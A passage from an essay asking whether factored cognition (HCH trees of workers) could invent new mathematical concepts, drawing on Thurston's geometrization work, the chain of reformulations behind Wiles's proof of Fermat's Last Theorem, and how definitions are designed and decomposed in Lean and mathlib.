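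He then turned to three-manifolds, which look like ordinary three-dimensional space near each of their points. Over several years he built an intuition for those with hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. This led him to the geometrization conjecture, which is roughly that every three-manifold can be split into pieces with standard geometries. Two or three years later he proved it for Haken manifolds. Most topologists regarded hyperbolic geometry as an obscure side branch and took a while to see what the conjecture meant or why it was relevant.

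This time Thurston concentrated on teaching people the background. He wrote notes for a graduate course and sent instalments every couple of months to a list that grew to about 1,200 people. Many ran seminars on the notes, and a typical group told him it had spent three weeks working through the details of one section. At a workshop in 1980 he found he could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour to explain them to analysts, and the reverse was true of other parts. Nobody there had the background to understand many of the remaining parts in less than an hour.

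Thurston published definitions and ways of thinking but was slow to publish proofs, which left theorems for others to prove. They found new proofs of his geometrization conjecture for Haken manifolds, and the field thrived. Thurston concluded that mathematicians had needed his ways of thinking more than his proof. He also thought his proof was unlikely to extend to the full conjecture, which Perelman later proved by a different method.

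The two cases contrast sharply, but Thurston was the main actor in both, and the only account of them here is his own. The subjects also differed, so we can't tell from them how much his change of approach mattered. Armand Borel, a former member of Bourbaki, suspected that a lack of solid proofs had harmed the geometrization programme too.

### What a tree of workers would lose

A worker can use a lemma without understanding its proof, and Thurston's argument doesn't show otherwise. But if the lemma doesn't help, she has to decide what to ask next or which definition to try. For that she needs what the worker who proved it learned along the way, such as the picture that suggested the proof or a case where the method nearly failed. Thurston's argument is therefore a much more serious challenge to factored cognition for choosing concepts than for dividing a proof into lemmas.

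The loss can build up. If each report kept nine tenths of what mattered, a message passed through ten reports would keep only about a third, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Workers could attach references to the original notes, but then somebody near the top would have to read them. Some parts of Thurston's proof took an hour to explain to trained mathematicians, which is all the time an HCH worker has.

How much a tree loses may also depend on which mathematician's style it follows. Mac Lane recalled discussing with Atiyah, in Riyadh in 1982, how they each did research. Mac Lane started with the definitions and worked out what might be true of them. Atiyah thought hard about a vague situation and reached the definitions only near the end. A tree could divide Mac Lane's kind of work fairly easily, because he had exact definitions to hand over from the start. To divide Atiyah's, someone would first have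 to describe a situation that Atiyah himself still found vague.

### One eminent witness

In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn warned Thurston against generalizing from his own experience, because he was an extraordinarily powerful mathematician. They thought he had described the understanding a teacher wants to give students, which is enough to appreciate a subject but usually not to develop it. Developing it, they argued, requires the detailed papers. Thurston pointed out that experts had quickly come to believe Andrew Wiles's recent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on the basis of its high-level ideas. Jaffe and Quinn replied that the details were still inconclusive in December 1993, and they concluded that the written documents were primary.

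Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor, in *As Thurston Says?*, examine how philosophers and education researchers have used the essay, which has more than 900 citations. They object that people quote it as a neutral description of mathematics, although Thurston wrote it to defend his own practice. They also cite evidence that mathematicians disagree more than outsiders expect. In one survey, 112 mathematicians rated the same short proof, taken from a collection of famously elegant ones, and most placed it below the midpoint for beauty. In another, 109 judged whether an argument from elementary calculus was valid. Twenty-nine said yes and 80 said no, and those who said no gave three different reasons. (Some may have read it quickly.)

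So one mathematician's testimony can't establish how mathematicians in general understand things. Thurston himself said that documents may come much closer to carrying the life of a more algebraic field. Hanna and Larvor add that his argument, by its own logic, applies only to pioneering work that other mathematicians cannot yet assess. This limit makes the essay a poor guide to school teaching, but it matters less for factored cognition, where the dispute is about new concepts. Hanna and Larvor's other example is Shinichi Mochizuki, who developed a large new theory to prove the ABC conjecture, a statement about whole numbers. When they wrote, the few people who understood the theory were mostly his students or associates, and mathematicians disagreed about whether the proof was reliable.

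### Whether writing can carry enough

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, argues that understanding consists of abilities and that we can describe them, so it is not something private that only its owner can know. On this view, understanding groups means being able to recognize examples, tell different kinds apart, apply theorems about them and so on. He deliberately sets aside whether the abilities belong to a person, a program or a whole community. A tree of workers could therefore understand a concept even if no single worker did.

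One of his examples concerns sums of two squares. Both 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 4² + 7². This always works, because

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anyone can check this by multiplying out, but the calculation doesn't explain where the formula came from. A second proof uses the numbers a + bi, where i² = −1. The norm of a + bi is (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b². Replacing i with −i throughout a calculation keeps it valid, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms. The two brackets on the right of the formula are the real and imaginary parts of (a + bi)(c + di).

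A reader of the second proof, unlike a reader of the first, can replace i with √−2, which makes the norm a² + 2b², and conclude that products of numbers of that form also have that form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2 × 4². The extra understanding fits in a few lines, and a worker given only those lines could use it.

But describing an ability is easier than passing it on. We can say exactly what a good chess player does without enabling anyone else to do it. Avigad admits that twenty years ago he saw no way to say anything substantial about insight, and concentrated on the more routine parts of reasoning. Machine learning now offers one model of insight, but he notes that a neural network spreads its rules over so many parameters that nobody can write them out. An ability like that would be real and testable, but a worker couldn't convey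 it in a note.

Hamami and Morris, in *Understanding in Mathematics*, give a more exact account of what it takes to understand a proof. They say that a reader must reconstruct the proof's plan, which is a tree of intentions. The root is the intention to prove the theorem, and each intention splits into smaller ones until only single inferences remain. One plan for proving that n² + 3n is always even is to treat even n and odd n separately. If n = 2k, the expression is 2(2k² + 3k), and if n = 2k + 1, it is 2(2k² + 5k + 2). The reader must also be able to reproduce the reasoning behind each split.

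A tree of workers records the first part automatically, because its subquestions are the plan. For the second, each worker could add a sentence explaining why she split the question as she did. In this example, she might write that knowing whether n is even or odd is enough to answer the question. Finished proofs often omit such remarks. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, notes that Timothy Gowers also emphasizes the steps of discovery that finished proofs commonly leave out. However, every intention in Hamami and Morris's plans is to prove one statement from others. Their trees cannot include an intention such as "find a property of squares that every domino balances", so their account offers little on how to pass on the search for a concept.

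The history gives some reason to think that writing can convey ways of thinking as well. Thurston's notes reached people around the world, and the readers he describes asked mainly for more explanation. Terence Tao recalls in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that he came to understand how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's papers. But in both cases the readers were mathematicians who had weeks or years. These cases show that much of what Thurston thought papers leave out can be written down or recovered from writing, but they don't show that someone can absorb it within an hour.

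### The right proof after the first

In an essay based on a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will soon handle a reasonable share of research tasks, and asks what mathematicians want from a solved problem. His answer is a process with five stages. Somebody finds a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest and accept it. Finally, they work the result into the standard theory of the subject, in its natural generality and with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

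AI has sped up the early stages most. In a controlled test called First Proof, mathematicians gave four systems ten unpublished research problems. For seven of the problems, referees judged at least one solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revision. Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can absorb them, and he thinks authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it.

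Tao also worries about how machines write. A human author tends to leave signs of difficulty, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new idea, and heavy polishing can remove these signs. He expects the exposition to improve. Until it does, a tree of models that wrote reports this way would pass along the routine parts and lose the parts the next worker most needs.

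The last stage matters most for choosing concepts, because people often find the right definitions while reworking a proof they already have. Avigad notes that Richard Dedekind published four versions of one proof about factorization. Avigad and Morris found the same kind of gradual rebuilding in the proofs, from 1837 to 1927, of Dirichlet's theorem that sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … contain infinitely many primes. Dedekind's case fits the idea that this work happens in one mind, but several mathematicians reworked the proof of Dirichlet's theorem over 90 years, and each could start from what the last had written.

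Tao thinks that this final stage needs broad agreement and is the one that AI tools are least able to speed up, but he set theory-building aside as a subject that needs its own analysis. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year, was less cautious in his lecture at the congress. He predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose insightful definitions as well as proofs. The essay replies that correct proofs alone don't justify that prediction. AI systems do have one advantage over HCH's forgetful workers. As Tao points out, they train on theories that mathematicians have spent centuries digesting.

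## Fermat's Last Theorem as a chain of reformulations

Fermat's Last Theorem is the best historical case for working on a problem in pieces. It passed from one person to another several times before Andrew Wiles proved it, mostly through short statements. If mathematicians can write down only part of what they understand, these handoffs should have hindered progress.

Pierre de Fermat claimed in about 1637 that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. He proved this for n = 4 and Euler proved it for n = 3, which left the prime exponents p from 5 upwards. Ernst Kummer proved it for many of those in the nineteenth century. But *The Way to the Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Frey, 2009) cites a 1978 survey in which H. M. Edwards concluded that the theorem was no longer a subject of research, because nobody knew how to attack it.

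A reformulation replaces a problem with another statement whose proof would settle it. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the successful reformulation was that certain elliptic curves are modular, a statement that does not contain a, b or c from Fermat's equation, or their powers.

### Elliptic curves and modular forms

An elliptic curve consists of the solutions of a cubic equation such as y² = x³ − x, together with a point at infinity. The cubic must not give the curve a singular point, such as a crossing or a cusp. Another example is

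y² + y = x³ − x².

For each prime p, let b(p) be p + 1 minus the number of solutions modulo p, counting the point at infinity as a solution. Modulo 2, all four pairs (x, y) are solutions, so there are 5 points and b(2) = 3 − 5 = −2. Modulo 3, 5 and 7 there are 5, 5 and 10 points, so b(3) = −1, b(5) = 1 and b(7) = −2.

Now multiply out the infinite product

X × (1 − X)²(1 − X²)²(1 − X³)² … × (1 − X¹¹)²(1 − X²²)²(1 − X³³)² …

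The result begins X − 2X² − X³ + 2X⁴ + X⁵ + 2X⁶ − 2X⁷. The coefficients of X², X³, X⁵ and X⁷ are −2, −1, 1 and −2, the same numbers as before. The two lists agree at every prime, even at 11, the only prime modulo which the curve is singular. Ribet calls this identity "astounding" in *Galois representations and modular forms*.

The product is a modular form of level 11. The modular forms that matter here are functions on the upper half of the complex plane with infinitely many symmetries, and the level is a positive whole number that determines which symmetries. Each level has an associated surface, and the number of independent forms at that level equals the number of holes in the surface. The surface is a sphere at levels 1 to 10, so there are no forms at those levels, and a doughnut at level 11, where there is one independent form.

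An elliptic curve is modular if the coefficients of some modular form match its numbers b(p) in this way. The level of the form should be the curve's conductor, which is a product of the curve's bad primes. A prime is bad if the curve has a singular point modulo that prime. If each bad prime appears only once in the conductor, the curve is semistable.

The conjecture that all elliptic curves with rational coefficients are modular originated and became known independently of Fermat's equation. Yutaka Taniyama raised the idea as a tentative question at a conference in Japan in 1955, and Goro Shimura stated it as a conjecture in the early 1960s. According to Wiles (1995), in *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, it became widely known only through a 1967 paper by André Weil, which set it as an exercise for the interested reader and gave conceptual evidence for it.

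### A curve built from a solution

Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, where a, b and c have no common factor. The Frey curve of this solution is

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

The right-hand side is zero when x is 0, aᵖ or −bᵖ. The differences between these three numbers are aᵖ, bᵖ and aᵖ + bᵖ, which equals cᵖ. The square of the product of the differences is (abc)²ᵖ, which is the curve's discriminant apart from a power of 2. The bad primes are those that divide the discriminant. With a suitable choice of signs and order for a, b and c, the curve is semistable, so each bad prime divides its conductor only once. Apart from the power of 2, however, its discriminant is an enormous perfect power.

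The same construction works for squares, where solutions exist. The equation 4² + 3² = 5² gives the curve y² = x(x − 16)(x + 9). The differences between the roots of the right-hand side are 16, 9 and 25, and the square of their product is 60⁴. A change of coordinates removes a factor of 2⁸ and leaves 3⁴ × 5⁴, so the bad primes are 3 and 5 and the conductor is 15. Rubin and Silverberg's *A report on Wiles' Cambridge lectures* uses this curve as an example of a modular elliptic curve, with level 15. For p = 5 and above nobody had an example, since the aim was to prove that no solutions exist.

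Yves Hellegouarch had been connecting such curves with Fermat's equation since the late 1960s, but he used known results about the equation to prove things about elliptic curves. Gerhard Frey began similarly. While studying points of finite order on elliptic curves, he found that certain points of order p would nearly give a solution of Fermat's equation in a larger number system. In 1976 Barry Mazur determined which of these points can exist over the rational numbers, which made much of this research obsolete. Frey writes that it was then exciting to reverse the argument and start from a solution. Mazur had relied on modular forms, which also suggested where to look for a contradiction.

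In 1985 Frey announced in a lecture at Oberwolfach, a German research institute, that a curve built from a solution could not be modular. He had a strong reason but not a proof. The perfect power in the discriminant affects the curve's behaviour at its bad primes, and he predicted that this behaviour would not fit the surface that belongs to the conductor.

Hellegouarch had known the curve for well over a decade without connecting it to modular forms, much as Scholze had known the definition of condensed sets before Clausen persuaded him that it was useful. Writing down the curve takes one line. Frey, who knew both Fermat's equation and Mazur's methods, contributed the question of whether it could be modular.

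### Lowering the level to 2

Jean-Pierre Serre turned Frey's prediction into a precise problem. In a letter of August 1985, he stated two conjectures about modular forms and Galois representations and pointed out that, together with the Taniyama-Shimura conjecture, they imply Fermat's Last Theorem.

The points of an elliptic curve form a group in which three points on a straight line add up to zero. The points whose order divides p form a p × p grid, and their coordinates are algebraic numbers, which are solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. Each symmetry of the algebraic numbers, such as one that exchanges i and −i, rearranges the grid in a way that can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix of remainders modulo p. The curve's Galois representation modulo p assigns each symmetry its matrix, and it determines the remainder of b(q) modulo p for nearly every prime q. Modular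 forms also have Galois representations.

A bad prime q normally affects these matrices. Near q, the coordinates in the grid involve the pth root of a number that contains the factor q exactly as many times as the discriminant does. For Frey's curve, that number of times is a multiple of p, unless q is 2. The factors of q then come out of the root, just as the 7s do when √(49 × 3) simplifies to 7√3. Every prime factor of abc is a bad prime for the curve, but only 2 and p affect its representation modulo p, and p affects it only mildly.

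Serre conjectured that when a prime divides the level of a form once but has no effect on the representation, we can divide the level by that prime and find a form at the new level with the same representation. His second conjecture covers the prime p itself. People expected the proof to be easy and nicknamed the two conjectures "epsilon", after the usual symbol for a small quantity, but they turned out to be subtle. In the summer of 1986, Kenneth Ribet proved what was needed.

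Ribet's theorem gives the contradiction. One of a, b and c is even, so 2 is a bad prime of the Frey curve. Suppose, for illustration, that the others are 3, 7 and 13. The conductor is then 2 × 3 × 7 × 13 = 546. If the curve is modular, some form of level 546 has the same representation modulo p. Ribet's theorem removes the odd primes one at a time, which gives forms of level 182, 26 and finally 2. But the surface for level 2 is a sphere, so no form of level 2 exists. The same argument works for any list of bad primes, and therefore no Frey curve is modular. (The theorem also requires that the symmetries don't all preserve one line of p points in the grid, which Mazur had proved for these curves.)

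So if every semistable elliptic curve is modular, Frey curves cannot exist, and neither can solutions of Fermat's equation.

### What Wiles decided to count

Wiles started work in the late summer of 1986, as soon as he learned of Ribet's result. According to the citation for his 2016 Abel Prize, the modularity conjecture was then "widely believed to be completely inaccessible".

Wiles planned to match the numbers b(q) of a curve with the coefficients of a modular form modulo 3, then modulo 9, 27 and so on. This is enough because b(q) lies between −2√q and 2√q. For example, b(101) lies between −20 and 20, so its remainder modulo 81 determines it. He spent several months on powers of 2 before he saw that 3 was better. A theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell already showed that the representation modulo 3 comes from a modular form, unless it is reducible, meaning that all the symmetries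 preserve a line in the grid. Frey points out that Wiles's starting information therefore concerns only eight points, the 3 × 3 grid without its zero.

To get from 3 to its higher powers, Wiles used Mazur's theory of deformations of Galois representations. Mazur had been developing it to understand some families of representations that Haruzo Hida had constructed. A lifting of a representation modulo 3 is a more precise representation that reduces to it. The theory covers the liftings that satisfy certain conditions, chosen so that these liftings could plausibly come from modular forms. A ring R describes all of these liftings, and another ring T describes those that do come from modular forms. There is a natural map from R onto T, and Mazur had conjectured in some cases that it is an isomorphism. If it is, all of these liftings are modular, including the one that belongs to the curve.

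A map from one finite set onto another must be one-to-one if the first set is no larger than the second. R and T are infinite, so Wiles chose one modular lifting and compared two numbers, A and B, instead of sizes. A measures how much room R leaves for liftings that differ only slightly from the chosen one, and B measures how closely the chosen lifting's modular form agrees with others. Wiles proved that if A is at most B, then R and T are the same.

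To see what A and B count, consider a simplified case in which T describes two modular forms whose coefficients agree modulo 9. T consists of the pairs (m, n) of whole numbers that agree modulo 9, and B is 9. The pairs with m = 0 are the multiples of (0, 9), and the product of any two of them is a multiple of (0, 81). If we count two multiples of (0, 9) as the same when they differ by a multiple of (0, 81), there are nine of them, so A is also 9 if R equals T. If R described anything beyond these two forms, A would be larger than 9.

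Wiles made this discovery in the spring of 1991 and calls it the turning point of the proof, because he could now use B "to count Galois representations". He had found clues in a paper by Ernst Kunz on commutative algebra and in John Tate's account of part of Grothendieck's duality theory. He describes the proof as connecting "two strong but distinct traditions in number theory", one about Galois representations and modular forms and the other about special values of functions like the zeta function.

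One case still resisted, because the representation modulo 3 may be reducible. In May 1993 Wiles was reading a paper of Mazur's when he saw how to use 5 instead. For a curve E of this kind, he looked for a second semistable curve E′ with the same representation modulo 5 as E but an irreducible one modulo 3. The argument already worked for E′, so E′ is modular and its representation modulo 5 comes from a modular form. But E has the same representation modulo 5, so Wiles could apply the lifting argument again, this time with 5, and conclude that E is modular. (When the representation modulo 5 is reducible too, he could show directly that the curve is modular.)

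### The gap and the repair

Wiles announced the proof in three lectures in Cambridge in June 1993. For the remaining step, showing that A is at most B, he had tried to extend a construction of Matthias Flach's to build an Euler system, a tool that Victor Kolyvagin had introduced for bounding quantities like A. Nicholas Katz and Luc Illusie read this part critically, and that autumn their questions led Wiles to discover that it was incomplete and possibly flawed.

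Rubin and Silverberg wrote their report while the gap was open. They set out the proof as a series of implications, from Mazur's conjecture about R and T down to Fermat's Last Theorem. Because the proof was divided into separate statements, the gap affected only the results that depended on the missing bound, and they could state exactly which ones those were. Fermat's Last Theorem depended on the bound, but Wiles's proof that infinitely many essentially different elliptic curves are modular did not.

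Richard Taylor joined Wiles in January 1994 to repair the Euler system. They failed, and an attempt to redo the argument with powers of 2 reached an impasse in August. In September Wiles reexamined Flach's method one last time, mainly to describe the obstruction precisely. On 19 September he realized that he could complete an approach he had abandoned in 1991. It required adding carefully chosen primes to the conditions on the liftings, which gives R and T a much simpler structure. A theory that Ehud de Shalit had explained to him at the Cambridge conference supplied the missing step. Wiles and Taylor checked the details within days, and the two papers that contain the proof appeared in 1995, with a total length of 129 pages according to Wikipedia's *Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*. Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Taylor extended the result to all elliptic curves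 over the rational numbers in 1999.

### Which steps another person could take up

Someone could work on several links in the chain without knowing where they came from. Serre's conjectures, for example, are about modular forms in general. *Understanding Fermat's Last Theorem's Proofs* (2025) reduces the contributions of Ribet and Wiles to one sentence each: Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem is true if every semistable elliptic curve is modular, and Wiles proved that every such curve is modular. Wiles's theorem does not depend on the Frey curve.

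Wiles also delegated a subquestion. He needed Mazur's theory to cover a further type of representation, and in autumn 1989 he asked his student Ravi Ramakrishna to prove that it did. Ramakrishna finished two years later, and Wiles used the result. This is ordinary lemma-level decomposition, since Mazur had already defined the terms.

In two other steps, though, Frey and Wiles each found the question as well as an answer. Nobody had asked Frey whether Hellegouarch's curve was modular, or asked Wiles for a pair of numbers that would show R and T to be equal. Each drew on a combination of areas that few people knew. Wiles had spent years on Iwasawa theory, which belongs to the tradition about special values, and had used Galois representations in that work.

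Ribet's reaction is the best evidence that this choice was not obvious, even to an expert. He had proved the previous link and knew of the conjecture that R and T are the same. He later explained that counting was a natural approach because mathematicians could construct Galois representations from modular forms but not the other way round, so they could try to show that the two collections have the same size. But Ribet says he was astonished when Wiles announced the proof in 1993, because he had not thought anyone could succeed by working directly with the map from R to T.

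Frey's reformulation would also have been hard for a tree of workers to choose. It replaced Fermat's Last Theorem with a much stronger statement about infinitely many curves, and most people thought they had no way to prove that statement. Workers who judged a split by whether its parts looked easier than the original would have rejected it. A worker could have reported in its favour that mathematicians were developing new methods for elliptic curves and modular forms, while work on Fermat's equation itself had nearly stopped. But Wiles recalls that, apart from one special case, nobody had made progress on getting from Galois representations back to modular forms, so a fair report would also have been discouraging.

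The proof supports the premise that major results need new concepts, but hardly any of its main concepts came from work on Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had studied elliptic curves and modular forms since the nineteenth century for other reasons, Mazur wanted to understand Hida's families, and Grothendieck's geometry lay behind much of the theory. Workers in a tree that started from Fermat's equation would have had little reason to develop any of these concepts if they pursued only what the equation seemed to require. The tree would have needed workers who developed concepts for their own sake, or at least for other problems, and a record where others could find them later.

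The chain shows that people can compress a reframing into a sentence and pass it on, but the sentence is enough only for someone who already knows its terms. *Understanding Fermat's Last Theorem's Proofs* describes its own summary as "a proof outline up to a definition of the word modular". The definition takes a page or so, but learning to use it takes years. Everyone who moved the problem forward had already spent those years, whereas an HCH worker has an hour. Other experts have at least been able to reuse the reframing. Billerey and Freitas, in *The generalized Fermat equation*, describe how number theorists have combined the approach with Henri Darmon's ideas to get results on equations of the form xʳ + yʳ = Czᵖ.

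Wiles worked largely alone for almost seven years before the announcement, which makes him an obvious example of such work taking one mind, but the repair of his proof fits that view less well. In February 1994 Darmon encouraged him to explain part of his old approach again, because it gave a quick way to find infinitely many modular curves. Wiles did so in a lecture at Princeton but still didn't consider using the approach to close the gap. By then he had already heard about de Shalit's theory and knew the extra primes he would need. All the main pieces of the solution were available about seven months before he put them together, and a colleague with a list of them might have done it sooner. But the solution also depended on switching from one kind of extra prime to another. Wiles made that switch "almost unconsciously" during the Princeton lecture, so it is hard to see who could have put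 it on the list.

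## Designing definitions in Lean and dividing proofs by blueprint

People who translate a proof into Lean now first write a blueprint, which states every definition and lemma in ordinary mathematical language and shows which ones depend on which. Software by Patrick Massot displays the blueprint as a graph. A similar list of the available pieces might have helped someone repair Wiles's proof sooner.

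A blueprint for the mutilated chessboard would need only four entries: the definition of a square's colour, the lemma about dominoes, the lemma that counts the squares of each colour, and the theorem. Two strangers could each prove one of the lemmas, but neither could start until somebody had written the definition, because both lemmas depend on it.

### Claiming lemmas one at a time

Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so once someone has stated a lemma, others can use it while a volunteer works on the proof. Lean tracks which results still depend on an unfinished proof.

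Some of these volunteers work much like the workers in factored cognition. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend proved individual entries in a blueprint for the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among large numbers. At a workshop in New York in June 2025, participants finished the remaining entries in five eight-hour days. Alex Kontorovich, who had designed the blueprint, then added the last step.

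The Liquid Tensor Experiment was a harder test because the proof was new and Scholze, its author, wasn't sure of it. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* reports that he found the proof in one working week in July 2019, almost entirely in his head. He finished before the weekend because he doubted that he could rebuild the argument after two days away from it. In December 2020 he publicly challenged Lean's users to check it.

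Johan Commelin led the project and posted separate pieces of it on Zulip, the discussion board for Lean users. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student in Cambridge, took on Gordan's lemma, which concerns whole-number solutions of linear inequalities and was close to his own field, and spent a week on it. The group finished the part that worried Scholze most on 29 May 2021 and the whole theorem on 14 July 2022. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists took part.

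The project divided a proof that one person could barely hold in his head into tasks for people who mostly didn't understand the whole. However, the contributors didn't work from written statements alone, because they could ask Scholze questions on Zulip throughout. The project also started from a finished proof, so it shows only that a group can check such an argument in pieces.

The next well-known project was much faster. In November 2023 Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved the polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture, and Tao organized a Lean version of the proof that volunteers completed in about three weeks. The theorem concerns a set A of equally long strings of 0s and 1s, which we add place by place modulo 2. If the sums of two members of A form a set at most K times as large as A, then at most 2K¹² shifted copies of one subgroup no larger than A cover A.

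A later paper lowered the exponent from 12 to 11. In his talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), who created the program, quotes Tao's account of the update. Tao's group changed the number in the final theorem and reran the checker, and about 90 per cent of the lines still worked. People had to look only at the steps that failed. The work of updating a result is easy to divide in this way when its definitions stay the same.

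### One definition for every kind of limit

Changing or choosing a definition is harder, and limits are an example. In a calculus course, x can approach a number a from both sides, from the left or from the right, or it can go to +∞ or −∞. The values f(x) can behave in the same five ways, which makes 25 definitions of a limit. A basic theorem says that if f(x) approaches b as x approaches a, and g(y) approaches c as y approaches b, then g(f(x)) approaches c. With five possibilities at each of three places, it has 125 versions. A textbook contains proofs of one or two and describes the rest as similar, but in Lean somebody would have to write every proof.

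Mathlib avoids this by defining limits with the filters that Cartan developed for Bourbaki. A filter on a set X is a collection of subsets of X that includes X itself, the intersection of any two members, and every subset of X that contains a member. The filter at a number a consists of all sets that contain some interval around a. The filter at +∞ consists of all sets that contain every number beyond some point. The filter for sequences consists of all sets of whole numbers that leave out only finitely many.

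Let F be a filter on the inputs of f, and G a filter on its outputs. Then f tends to G along F if

for every V in G, the set of all x with f(x) in V belongs to F.

For example, let f(x) = 1/x, let F be the filter at +∞, and let G be the filter at 0. Any set V in G contains all numbers between −ε and ε for some positive ε. Since 1/x lies in V whenever x is larger than 1/ε, the set of all x with 1/x in V belongs to F. This is the usual statement that 1/x approaches 0 as x grows.

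The theorem with 125 versions now has a single short proof. Suppose f tends to G along F, and g tends to H along G. Take any W in H, and let V be the set of all y with g(y) in W. Then V belongs to G, so the set of all x with f(x) in V belongs to F. For each of these x, g(f(x)) is in W, so g∘f tends to H along F. The proof doesn't involve numbers, so it covers sequences and abstract spaces too.

The definition also exposes the common mistake of assuming that limits always compose. Many textbooks ignore the value of g at b when they define the limit of g(y) as y approaches b. Let f(x) be 0 for every x, and let g(y) be 0 except that g(0) = 1. Then f(x) approaches 0, and g(y) approaches 0 as y approaches 0 under the textbook definition, but g(f(x)) is always 1. In terms of filters, f tends to the filter at 0, while the limit of g uses a filter that excludes the point 0. The two filters don't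 match, so Lean won't combine the limits.

Choosing filters still left open whether the empty set may belong to one. Cartan excluded it, but Buzzard, Commelin and Massot (2019), in *Formalising perfectoid spaces*, explain that mathlib allows it because the wider definition is more convenient. Given a function f from X to Y, we can pull a filter on Y back to X by taking every set that contains all x with f(x) in V, for some V in the filter. If f is always 1 and the filter is the neighbourhood filter at 0, V can be the interval from −1/2 to 1/2. Then f never takes a value in V, so the pullback contains the empty set. Under Cartan's rule this pullback would not be a filter, and lemmas about pullbacks would need an extra condition. The drawback of mathlib's definition is that every function tends to every point along a filter containing the empty set, so the theorem that limits are unique has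 to assume that the filter does not contain it.

A worker could understand either side of this trade-off within an hour, but to choose between them she would have to know how often later work pulls filters back and how often it relies on unique limits. This question is easy to divide among workers once a library exists, because they can count the uses file by file, but whoever writes the first file has no uses to count. Johannes Hölzl, who began mathlib's topology, didn't have to guess, because he had already built a theory of limits on filters in Isabelle, another proof assistant.

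### Conventions that only a library needs

In Lean, 1/0 equals 0. This causes no contradiction, because the theorem that (a/b) × b = a still requires b to be nonzero. The convention lets people write a/b without first proving that b isn't zero. Buzzard and his co-authors initially treated inversion as a function on nonzero elements only, and found every step of one proof slightly painful. They then let inversion apply everywhere and required it to be continuous only at nonzero points, and the proof went smoothly. The saving at each step is tiny and matters only because it recurs throughout the library.

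The hierarchy of algebraic structures causes a subtler problem. Mathlib records that every ring is a group under addition, so Lean can apply theorems about groups to rings automatically. It also records that every metric space has a topology that comes from its distance. But there are two ways to put a topology on the product of two metric spaces. We can define a distance on the product and take its topology, or combine the topologies of the two spaces. The two results are equal, but proving this takes a theorem, and Lean's automatic search treats two structures as the same only if they agree by definition. Mathlib therefore defines a metric space as a distance, a topology and a proof that the two match.

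Someone writing the definition on paper would have no reason to include the topology. The fault in the ordinary version appears only when someone else forms a product and finds that the search no longer works. This supports a modest form of the premise that a concept's value shows across a whole field, though here the field is a library and the fault appears the next time someone tries to use the definition.

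### Changing a definition, and who decides

The Liquid project had to change one of its main definitions halfway through. Its theorem states that certain Ext groups are zero. The first of these groups, Ext¹, describes the ways of building a larger object out of two given ones. The contributors first defined Ext for pairs of objects and later needed it for complexes, which are sequences of objects joined by maps. Commelin and Topaz report that results that relied only on the listed properties of Ext did not have to change. The new definition affected only proofs that depended on how Ext was constructed, and Lean identified all of them.

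In a library the size of mathlib, the same kind of change can affect work by hundreds of people. By March 2026, mathlib contained more than 120,000 definitions and about 250,000 theorems, according to Quanta Magazine. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes a deprecation system that gives people time to update their own projects after such changes. Some of the labour is becoming easier. De Moura mentions that Kim Morrison used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to reorganize more than 10,000 lines across mathlib. If AI does the rewriting, the obstacle that probably kept Bourbaki from adopting categories becomes much smaller, but somebody still has to decide whether the new definition is better.

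A small group of maintainers decides which definitions mathlib uses, after review and public discussion. The mathematician Emily Riehl told Quanta that the process has been largely democratic, but that it ends in one choice even when several would be correct, which leaves some people unhappy. An earlier attempt to digitize mathematics, the QED Manifesto of 1994, quickly broke down in arguments about which definitions and frameworks to use. Mathlib's choices suit number theory and algebraic geometry better than graph theory.

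A blueprint can't remove this bottleneck. In *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (2020), van Doorn and Ebner observed that expert users maintain most large libraries, which takes them considerable time, and that outsiders may find it difficult or impossible to understand one well enough to contribute. In autumn 2026 mathlib had around 3,000 proposed changes waiting, more than 600 of them in active review.

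It is also hard to find people to write definitions. Buzzard notes in *On the ingredients for Fermat*, a set of slides about his project, that mathlib had contained schemes for years but still lacked the definition of a curve over a field. Anyone who contributes a definition must also prove the basic theorems that make it usable. Definitions also lack the clear goal and moment of success that a lemma gives a volunteer, because a definition succeeds only when other people build on it.

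### Whether a definition means what people think

Lean checks that a proof follows from the definitions, but it can't check that the definitions express what their authors intended. Commelin and Topaz point out that if someone had defined every Ext group to be zero, the main theorem of the Liquid project would have been trivially true, and Lean would have accepted it. The theorem's statement depends on several thousand definitions, so hardly anyone will read them all.

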